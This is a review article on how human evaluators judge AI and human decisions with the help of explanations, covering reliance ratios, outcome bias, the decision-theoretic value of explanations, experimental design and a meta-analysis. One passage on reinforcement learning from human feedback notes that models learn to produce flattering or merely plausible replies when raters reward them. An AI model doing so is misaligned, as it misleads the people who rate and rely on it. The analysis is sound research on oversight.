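# Human feedback and explainable machine learning in the evaluation of decisions

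## What is being judged, by whom, and with what help?

People often have to judge decisions they did not make. A doctor checks the dose that a computer system recommends, and a paid rater marks a chatbot's answers. Explainable machine learning develops ways to show why a model, a program that has learned from examples, produced a particular output. It can help these people by presenting reasons or evidence alongside the decision. People can also help the model, since their verdicts and reasons can be used as training data.

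*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a task in which online raters judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's replies were factually right. In a representative item, a user has asked why some lakes are green. The chatbot replies that the cause is algae that thrive on phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater must judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater may search the web before marking the sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. In some versions of the task, the rater also sees an automated fact-check above the sentence. To produce it, a second model split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote a short argument about each claim and added a verdict with a confidence figure.

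The decision under review is the choice, prediction or answer that someone has to judge, whether a machine or a person made it. Here it is the sentence about algae, and the rater is the evaluator. The box contains a verdict and an explanation, which is information about why a decision was made or information that helps show whether it is right. The rater's mark is human feedback, which also includes preferences, corrections and reasons.

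Many experiments use only one model, which recommends an answer and explains it, and the evaluator decides whether to accept the recommendation. People's decisions can also be evaluated. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends 30 mg of penicillin and a doctor who prescribes 50 mg. The doctor evaluates the system's output, and a colleague who later audits the prescription evaluates the doctor's decision. The patient's reduced pain is the outcome, which is distinct from both the output and the decision.

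A person or a machine makes a decision, and the evaluator judges it with or without seeing an explanation. That judgement may settle the case, as when the doctor changes the dose, or it may return to a model as training data and alter the model's later decisions and explanations. DeepMind's fact-checking assistant came out of such a feedback loop. Jain and colleagues trained it on fact-checks that people had written, and they also asked those people which of two fact-checks they preferred. They then trained another model to predict these preferences and used its scores to choose which of the assistant's many attempts appeared in the box.

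Evaluators can also learn from outcome feedback, which means being told the right answer after making a judgement. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether a person or an AI system had written a short text, and the study's website showed the correct answer after each judgement.

The reasons people give to models serve a different purpose from the explanations people receive. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, imagine an expert who labels a CV as a good fit for an academic job and adds that the candidate has a PhD and many publications. For a learning program, that reason is a constraint on which parts of the input should matter, but it is incomplete. The same expert might justify the next candidate by industrial experience and grant income, so the program has to treat each reason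 as applying only to similar cases. An expert can also accept a model's answer but reject the reasons behind it, and a label of "correct" would hide that disagreement.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in what they show the evaluator. The examples for the first three kinds below use a loan application, the running example in a survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. The examples for the next two use a claim from the DeepMind study that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

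- A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output: salary counted heavily towards approval, and age slightly against it.
- Similar examples are earlier cases that support the answer: three past applicants with much the same income, all of whom repaid.
- A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the decision: with a salary 3,000 euros higher, the applicant would have got the loan.
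- Written reasons argue in ordinary language: adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg, so the claim holds.
- Quoted evidence leaves the argument to the reader: the entry in a US government food database that lists the 58.8 mg.
- A guided explanation directs the evaluator to parts of a case, or through steps of checking, without stating a verdict: Shu and colleagues gave readers short hints that began "Look for" and named a feature of the wording or structure.

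All of these explanations concern a single case. Others describe a whole model, for instance by giving its overall accuracy or by summarizing it as a set of rules ("approve if salary exceeds this figure and no payment is overdue").

### How a model works and whether it is right

An evaluator may want to know how the model reached its answer or whether the answer is correct, and knowing the first does not establish the second. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this distinction. Let *f* be the true rule that links each case *X* to its right answer, and *g* the rule the model has learned. The model errs wherever *f*(*X*) and *g*(*X*) differ. Most explanation methods compute their output from *g*, so they can help a person understand *g*, but they carry no separate information about *f* and therefore none about where the model errs.

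A person's own knowledge can close the gap. A doctor who knows where the prostate lies in a scan can notice that a model has relied on the wrong region. Chen and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about such knowledge, explanations cannot improve a person's understanding of the right answer or of the model's errors. This result depends on their set-up, in which the explanation comes only from the model, whereas a quotation from an outside source adds new information about the world.

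Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same point in practical terms. They argue that an explanation helps with a single decision to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. They compare two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the line in a trusted encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace, so the person can check the answer at a glance. In the second, a model labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, which a person would discover only by reading the whole review.

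The clearest example is a maze, where finding a route takes a long search but following one that someone has drawn takes seconds. This check can confirm that a route exists, but a drawn route that runs through a wall does not prove that none exists. Similarly, a flaw in the reasoning does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong. If a model diagnoses lung cancer by pointing to a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to be suspicious but must still examine the scan, because the patient may have cancer anyway.

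Fok and Weld argue that when someone is judging a single case, an explanation's checkability matters more than its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation that points to decisive evidence still lets the person check the decision. Faithfulness matters more than checkability for a developer who wants to repair a model, or an auditor who must find out whether it used an applicant's race, because they are examining how the model actually works.

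### Good decisions and good outcomes

So far, "right" has meant "matches the true answer", but many decisions are made under uncertainty, and a sound decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive surgery, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years, against 10 without it, and whether this man survives doesn't change that comparison.

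The 20 students in the experiment rated the physician's decision higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed, with averages of 0.85 and −0.05 on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.77 in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

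Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. After a patient dies, an evaluator who does not know what the physician knew may reasonably suspect that the risks were higher than usual. The results of many similar decisions also show how likely each outcome is. Baron and Hershey's objection to judging decisions by their outcomes applies when the evaluator already has all the information the decision-maker had, as their students did.

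An evaluator could judge decisions against an answer key of correct choices instead of by their outcomes. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found that he could not credibly build such a key for a study of insurance claims, because experts would have had to work through every case and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. He instead tests whether a decision-maker's choices are consistent with each other, meaning that they respond to probabilities and stakes as a stated theory of rational choice requires. This test needs no answer key, but someone who reasons consistently from false beliefs can pass it.

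Some tasks allow a firmer answer key than others. Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text because they had generated the AI versions themselves. The DeepMind team treated the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as the truth, which is a good standard but still relies on human judgement. Whether a defendant will reoffend becomes known only later, and partly by chance. Competent people can reasonably disagree about whether a ruling was fair or a poem is good, and on matters of taste the evaluator's own preference is the standard. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, a 2024 paper on experimental method, requires an identifiable ground truth for any study that scores how well people decide. Experiments that count correct judgements therefore provide only indirect evidence about fairness.

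### Reliance and complementary performance

An evaluator who sees a machine's output can rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, more often than the evaluator would have erred alone. The comparison with unaided work is needed because some cases are hard for both people and machines. Suppose that raters working alone misjudge 38 of the 100 sentences that an assistant gets wrong, and that with its help they misjudge 50. Over-reliance accounts for the extra 12. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right.

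Many researchers count every acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance, without comparing how likely the evaluator and the system were to be right. Fok and Weld object that this grades people by luck. If an evaluator is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999%, an unsure evaluator does well to defer, even on the rare occasion when the system fails. They would instead ask, as in the surgeon's case, whether the evaluator followed the judgment more likely to be right.

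Complementary performance is performance by a person and a machine together that is better than either achieves alone. It can differ greatly between people who rely on the machine equally well. Fok and Weld imagine an image-sorting model that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations show people exactly when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the model's answer in those cases and sorts the other images unaided, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55% in the same way.

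Such gains require people and machines to make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three people with Anthropic's model Sonnet on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The panels got 62.5% right and the model 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the model wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. None of the methods the team tried captured that gain consistently.

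### Two fields and their joining

Programs that explain their conclusions are older than modern machine learning. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. In the 2010s, worry about bias in software for criminal sentencing and credit increased demand for what people now call explainable AI.

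Interactive machine learning developed separately, among researchers who wanted users to shape a model while it learned. In Query-by-Browsing, an early system that Dix and colleagues describe, a user marks wanted and unwanted rows in a database, and the program infers a search query from the marks. If the query is wrong, the user marks more rows.

According to Teso and colleagues, explainable AI showed people a model's reasons but gave them no way to respond, while most interactive systems took people's input without showing how the model had used it. EluciDebug, an email sorter, was the first system to combine the two explicitly. It showed users which words it used to separate work mail from personal mail, and let them raise or lower a word's weight directly instead of relabelling messages one by one. Researchers later extended the idea to neural networks as explanatory interactive learning,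 in which a person corrects a model's explanations as well as its outputs.

This question became more important once developers began to train chatbots on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If raters mistakenly reward replies that flatter them or merely sound right, the model learns to produce more such replies. Shi and colleagues add that rating gets harder with each generation of models, as the outputs become longer and more complex. Jain and colleagues expect research on helping raters to get harder too, because as models approach expert level, it becomes more difficult to collect reference answers good enough to show whether the help works.

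## How can one tell whether an explanation improved a judgement?

Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 decisions from an AI system, 80 of which are right. Without explanations, she rejects 8 of the right decisions and catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 72 + 10 = 82 of her judgements are correct. With explanations, she rejects only 4 right decisions but also catches only 6 wrong ones, so 76 + 6 = 82 of her judgements are again correct. A count of correct judgements alone would miss that she now accepts 90 decisions instead of 82, and that 14 of those are wrong instead of 10.

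Whether this shift, from 10 missed errors and 8 needless rejections to 14 and 4, is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless rejection, the total harm rises from 10 × 5 + 8 = 58 units to 14 × 5 + 4 = 74. If a needless rejection does more harm than a missed error, the explanations have helped.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out which accuracies are possible at each rate of acceptance. If 80 of a system's 100 decisions are right, an evaluator who accepts 82 must accept at least 2 wrong ones, so she can make at most 98 correct judgements. If she accepts 90, she can make at most 90. In this example she accepts 82 without explanations and 90 with them, and makes 18 errors each time. Without explanations, 2 of the errors come from accepting too many decisions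 and 16 from choosing the wrong ones to reject. With explanations, the split is 10 and 8. Her rejections are then slightly more accurate (6 out of 10 hit a wrong decision, against 10 out of 18) but much rarer. If she rejects 40 or more decisions, she cannot beat the system's own score of 80, because at most 20 of those rejections can be correct.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often people follow a system from how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, which is a fairer standard than a perfect score. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment, over- and under-reliance accounted for only a small part of the gap between people and this ideal, so changing how much people trusted the system would have helped little.

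### Two reliance ratios

The counts so far do not show whether the system misled the evaluator, since she might have made the same mistakes on her own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to judge each case before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then look only at cases where the person's initial judgement and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

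- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the correct advice, out of all cases in which the person starts wrong and the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the correct initial judgement, out of all cases in which the person starts right and the advice is wrong.

Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose the evaluator in the example had first judged all 100 cases alone, got 72 right, and never changed her mind when the system agreed with her.

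| Initial judgement | System's decision | Cases | Right at the end, no explanation | Right at the end, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 82 | 82 |

Without explanations, RAIR is 12/20 = 60% and RSR is 10/12 = 83%. With explanations, RAIR rises to 16/20 = 80% and RSR falls to 6/12 = 50%. The table also shows that, of the 20 cases the system gets wrong, she errs on 8 alone, 10 with its advice, and 14 with advice and explanations. Over-reliance therefore grows from 2 cases to 6 when explanations are added.

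Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment where 199 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Everyone received advice from a program, and about half also saw a feature attribution that highlighted the words behind the program's answer. The explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5% and final accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The team concluded that the explanations had reduced under-reliance.

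However, a low RAIR does not necessarily reflect a mistake. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the program was right on exactly half of them, while the participants were right on about 55% before they saw its advice. A participant who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore all of it, scoring 0% on RAIR and 100% on RSR. The ratios do not measure how well people could have responded to the advice with the information they had.

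In other experiments, explanations have also moved the ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included similar examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature attributions alone, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide these opposing changes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. Yet when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, people can raise their share of appropriate responses just by accepting more of its advice.

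Researchers also disagree about what to call these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, lists a case in which someone starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and switches to it. Depending on the scheme, this is called "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". Two studies that report less over-reliance may therefore not have measured the same thing.

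Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked for an initial judgement may anchor on it, and that in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start. A study that collects initial judgements can show who changed their mind, but its results may therefore not reflect how people would behave without that step.

### What an explanation could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions that someone makes with it. One of their examples is a physician who has to decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. They set up the problem in five steps:

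1. List the possible actions *a*. Here these are to do the biopsy or not.
2. List the possible states of the world *s*, which the physician cannot observe when choosing. The disease is present or absent.
3. Give each combination a utility *u*(*a*, *s*). A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1 and a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0. Leaving out the biopsy scores *ε*, a fixed number between 0 and 1.
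4. List the signals *v*, meaning everything the physician sees before choosing: the features of the case *x*, such as a scan, the model's prediction *ŷ* and the explanation *z*.
5. Estimate from past cases how often each signal occurs together with each state. This gives a joint probability *p*(*v*, *s*).

They then imagine an ideal Bayesian agent who knows all these probabilities and reasons without error. On seeing a signal, this agent calculates the probability of each state, *p*(*s* | *v*) = *p*(*v*, *s*) / *p*(*v*), and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of a biopsy is the probability of disease, so the agent orders one whenever that probability is above *ε*. The probability must therefore be above 50% when *ε* = 0.5, but only above 10% when *ε* = 0.1.

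After each signal, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given that signal, and its average score over all signals is *R*(*V*). Without a signal, the agent takes the single action that is best for the whole population and scores *R*(∅). The value of the information is the difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

For example, suppose 40% of patients have the disease and *ε* = 0.5. An agent who knows only this rate orders no biopsies and scores 0.5. Then suppose scans divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. The agent now orders biopsies only for the high-risk group, scoring 0.7 there and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.6.

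Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation, which these figures can illustrate:

- The **theoretical value** is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the gain from using everything in the features perfectly. Here it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation.
- The **human-complementary value** is the part of that gain that people do not already capture. Suppose physicians without explanations choose half the patients for biopsy, and 60% of those chosen have the disease. Their score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, which leaves 0.05 to gain.
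- The **behavioural value** is the difference that the explanation makes to people's actual scores in an experiment. If physicians who see it average 0.58, it is 0.03, or three-fifths of what was available.

The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without explanations do worse than someone who knew only the overall rate of disease. In that case, the experimenters could have improved performance just by telling participants the rate.

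Guo and colleagues also applied the biopsy example to hospital records, with heart dysfunction as the disease, blood tests as the measure of who had it, and *ε* = 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without any patient information. They also compared four types of explanation, two that used feature attributions and two that showed a similar past patient. The similar patients provided more information about the disease than the feature attributions did, but every type provided far less than the full record, so a physician would still have had to work from the scan itself.

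The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. No physician took part, and the team reconstructed physicians' decisions by applying a simple rule to radiology reports. The value would mean that these decisions captured almost nothing of what the records contained, but it may reflect the rule more than the radiologists.

These estimates depend on several choices by the researcher. In this example, leaving out a biopsy scores *ε* whether or not the patient is ill, so a missed disease gets the same score as a biopsy rightly avoided. When the harm from each kind of error is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value at many thresholds and reporting the lowest value. Images are a further problem because no two scans are identical, so an agent who had memorised the records would get every one right. The team therefore groups similar scans and checks the agent's score on records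 held back from the estimate, so the benchmark depends partly on the grouping.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the features and the prediction cannot help an ideal agent who already has both. In symbols, *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The proof rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing anything more about the true state, the produced signal cannot lead to better decisions than the original. A heat map over a scan is such a signal. Anyone who has the scan, the prediction and the explanation program can generate the heat map, so adding it cannot raise the ideal agent's score. It cannot lower the score either, because the agent can ignore it, so the score stays the same. By the same reasoning, an ideal agent who has all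 of the model's inputs does not need its prediction.

So when such an explanation helps people, it is because they are not ideal agents. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people cannot extract all the information in the features. For example, a reader may overlook a telling phrase in a long review, and a highlight makes the phrase easier to find. Others have sound beliefs but choose carelessly or in a hurry, and an explanation can help them estimate whether the prediction is right, and so whether to adopt it. Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the model cannot judge the prediction or the reasons for it, so an explanation could help them only by giving direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

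Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Neither their conclusion nor the proposition covers explanations that bring in outside information, such as a passage from a web search.

Guo and colleagues see their result as a challenge to Fok and Weld, who hold that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. They object that an explanation can help without containing any proof. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong on a certain type of case doesn't help a doctor verify the model's answer, but it may lead her to rely on her own examination instead. This is a fair objection to verifiability as a general requirement, but it matters less for highlights and quotations, which are useful mainly when they lead the reader to something that settles the question.

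The framework can also help explain why similar explanations succeed in one experiment and fail in another. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one study in which people looked for fake hotel reviews and another in which they judged whether product reviews were positive. On the hotel reviews, people without explanations did little better than someone who knew only the share of fakes, leaving much room for improvement. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. On the product reviews, people's own judgements already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, and the effects ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. Researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations before running the full study.

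### The comparisons an experiment needs

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to separate it from the effect of the AI system's answer. This requires at least three randomly assigned groups: one that works without AI, one that sees the system's answers, and one that sees the answers with explanations. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the answers, and comparing the last two shows what the explanations add.

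Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared three groups, totalling 300 people, who worked alone, with a model's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. Half of the participants predicted from census records whether a person had a high income, and the others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations were short rules listing the details that were enough to determine the model's prediction. On the income task, both groups that saw predictions were clearly more accurate than people who worked alone, but there was no reliable difference between those two groups. Without the group that saw only predictions, the explanations would have appeared to cause an improvement that the predictions could have produced by themselves. On the reoffending task, all three groups were about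 equally accurate.

With 50 people for each combination of task and group, the experiment could detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one, so it does not rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

A test of complementary performance also needs a fourth comparison, with the AI system working alone. Alufaisan and colleagues gave predictions to 200 people, and only 14 of them were more accurate than the predictions they saw. Ten of those 14 were judging whether people would reoffend and had been given no explanations.

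Including a sham explanation also helps. In the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, some participants saw words highlighted at random. Their accuracy rose by 7 points, compared with 10 for the genuine highlights, and the margins of error overlap widely. Some of the benefit may have come from highlighting itself, perhaps because it made people read more carefully or made the system look more competent. Without the random highlights, the whole 10 points would have seemed to come from showing people the model's reasons.

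### Trust, satisfaction and predicting the model

Experiments of this kind are expensive, so researchers often use substitutes, such as asking people how much they trust a system or how helpful they find its explanations, or testing whether people can predict the model's answers. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these substitutes predict how well people decide.

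Participants in two experiments looked at photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals with known fat content or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised on the plate. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

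People who predicted the AI's answers were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging meals. People who judged the meals themselves with explanations trusted the version with ingredient lists more and found it more helpful, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals. A developer who followed these users' preference would therefore have chosen the explanation with which they caught fewer errors.

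Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from mental effort. Someone predicting the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. The people who predicted the AI's answers rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the similar meals, so the people who judged meals may have skipped the lists more often. The experiment did not measure skipping directly, but a follow-up with 11 people fits the idea. They thought aloud while judging meals, which would have made them attend to the explanations, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as the people who predicted the AI's answers had.

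On this task, people were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with both answers and explanations. The gain from explanations was statistically reliable, but the comparison groups without them had fewer than 20 people each. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

Trust is a poor substitute for reliance, partly because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People tended to report relying on the system less if they used the underlying evidence in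 their decisions, and more if they used its explanations. A higher rating may therefore partly reflect less checking. Ratings can also be manipulated. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias.

In Chen and colleagues' terms, asking people to predict the model's output shows whether they have learned its rule *g*, not whether they know the right answer *f* or can tell where the two differ. This is a sensible measure for a developer who needs to anticipate what a model will do. Satisfaction ratings are also useful, since people may ignore a tool they dislike, but neither measure can replace assessing the judgements themselves.

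### Are the experiments well specified?

Even an experiment that measures judgements directly may not support the conclusions researchers draw from it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if they gave those people enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, how the experimenters will score their decisions, and how the signals they see relate to the truth.

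They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. In a simplified version, participants know that the model is right 80% of the time, for delayed and punctual flights alike, but not how common delays are. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is late, it is correct just 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% of the time. Participants therefore need to know how common delays are to judge whether to trust a warning. If the experimenters withhold that number and score a participant who trusts the warning as over-reliant, they are partly testing whether she guessed it correctly.

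Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, there was a right answer to score people against, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these studies gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers paid participants by one rule and judged them by another, so someone who sensibly pursued the payment could look like a poor decision-maker.

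Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment has the same weakness. Participants received a general introduction to the program but no figure for its accuracy. When the researchers call a low RAIR under-reliance, they assume that people had reason to follow the advice more often.

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less vulnerable to this criticism, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. If people who see explanations are more accurate than people who do not, the explanations improved accuracy in that setting, even if nobody had enough information to decide perfectly. But an underspecified experiment cannot show that the people without explanations were reasoning badly, or which step went wrong. They may have started from a mistaken idea of how common delays are, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or reached the right conclusion and then made a poor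 choice.

Hullman and colleagues use an ideal Bayesian agent as a fixed standard for measuring losses. They do not claim that real people reason this way, and they invite anyone who rejects the standard to justify another with equal care.

Real evaluators seldom know exact error rates or have a written scoring rule, so an experiment that supplies both may seem artificial. Hullman and colleagues answer that withholding this information does not recreate real conditions. A traveller with an important meeting has reasons to worry about a delay and past experience of airlines, while a volunteer in an online study has neither. Volunteers will guess the missing information differently, and the experimenters will not know what they guessed.

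This answer is convincing for online volunteers working on unfamiliar tasks, but less so for doctors or professional fact-checkers, whose knowledge of their field is part of what an experiment should test. For experts, Hullman and colleagues suggest including people's own predictions in the decision problem. The experimenters would record each person's prediction before showing the AI's, then assess how well the person chooses between the two.

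## Do explanations improve judgements on average?

Experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 online workers sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. A review of AI support for clinicians, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a loss.

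A tally like this counts a study of 20 people as heavily as one of 4,000 and leaves out the size of each effect. A meta-analysis converts the results to a common scale, here the standardised mean difference, and averages them, giving more weight to more precise results.

### Explained answers against plain answers

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. He searched three databases, followed citations forwards and backwards, and kept only articles that met these conditions:

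- The explanation was a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation or a set of similar examples, and people saw it while they were deciding.
- The study was an experiment that measured how well people did the task itself. Predicting the model's output did not count.
- A control group worked either alone or with the AI system's answers only.
- Each participant worked under one condition, because practice under one can carry over to the next.
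- Each judgement was either right or wrong, or the article gave enough information to convert the results to that form.
- Haag could obtain the spread of the scores. He dropped eight articles because their authors did not reply to his request for it.

The results therefore apply to classification tasks, in which people choose between set options, and not to estimating a price, ranking candidates or writing a report. The three kinds of explanation do not include quoted evidence or guided explanations. Haag's counterfactual category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes short rules like those in the income and reoffending experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues.

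Haag measured performance as the share of correct judgements. He assumed that the true effect varies from study to study, so his figures estimate the average effect. People who had an AI system's answers with explanations outscored people working alone by 0.52 units (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; about 4,600 participants). They outscored people who had the answers without explanations by only 0.09 units (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants).

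In the income experiment, individual scores had a spread of about 10.6 percentage points, so 0.52 units would be five or six more correct judgements in every 100, and 0.09 would be about one more. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained answers scores higher than a randomly chosen person working alone about 64% of the time, but higher than one with plain answers only 52 or 53% of the time.

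Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI system's answers. The exact share is uncertain because the two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of the answers alone. In some studies the control group also saw how confident the system was, so those studies measured what explanations added to the answer and the confidence level together.

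### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag graded every study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Its criteria include how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded afterwards, and whether they could have picked which results to report. He rated 17 studies as low-risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high-risk.

In the low-risk studies, explanations improved on plain answers by 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Differences this large between the three groups would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.02). When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and its interval widened to include zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

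The drop from 0.09 to 0.07 is tiny, and either figure amounts to about one judgement in 100. The loss of significance means that the case for any average benefit depends partly on the weakest studies, but it does not show that explanations have no effect. The grades are also imperfect evidence of bias. Many of the concerns arose because articles did not describe how researchers assigned people to groups, and a badly reported experiment may still have been sound. Haag also leniently gave a low-risk rating to studies whose only fault was the lack of a published plan, since many fields rarely require one.

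In the comparison with people working alone, the low-risk studies instead had the larger effect, 0.62 against 0.37, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that AI support as a whole helps people is therefore much firmer than the evidence that explanations add to that benefit.

### No kind of explanation is clearly better

Compared with plain answers, feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 and similar examples improved it by 0.07, while counterfactual explanations reduced it by 0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant. This does not show that designers should choose them, because the estimates for the other two are so imprecise that either could be as good, and a direct test found no significant difference between the three kinds (*p* = 0.49).

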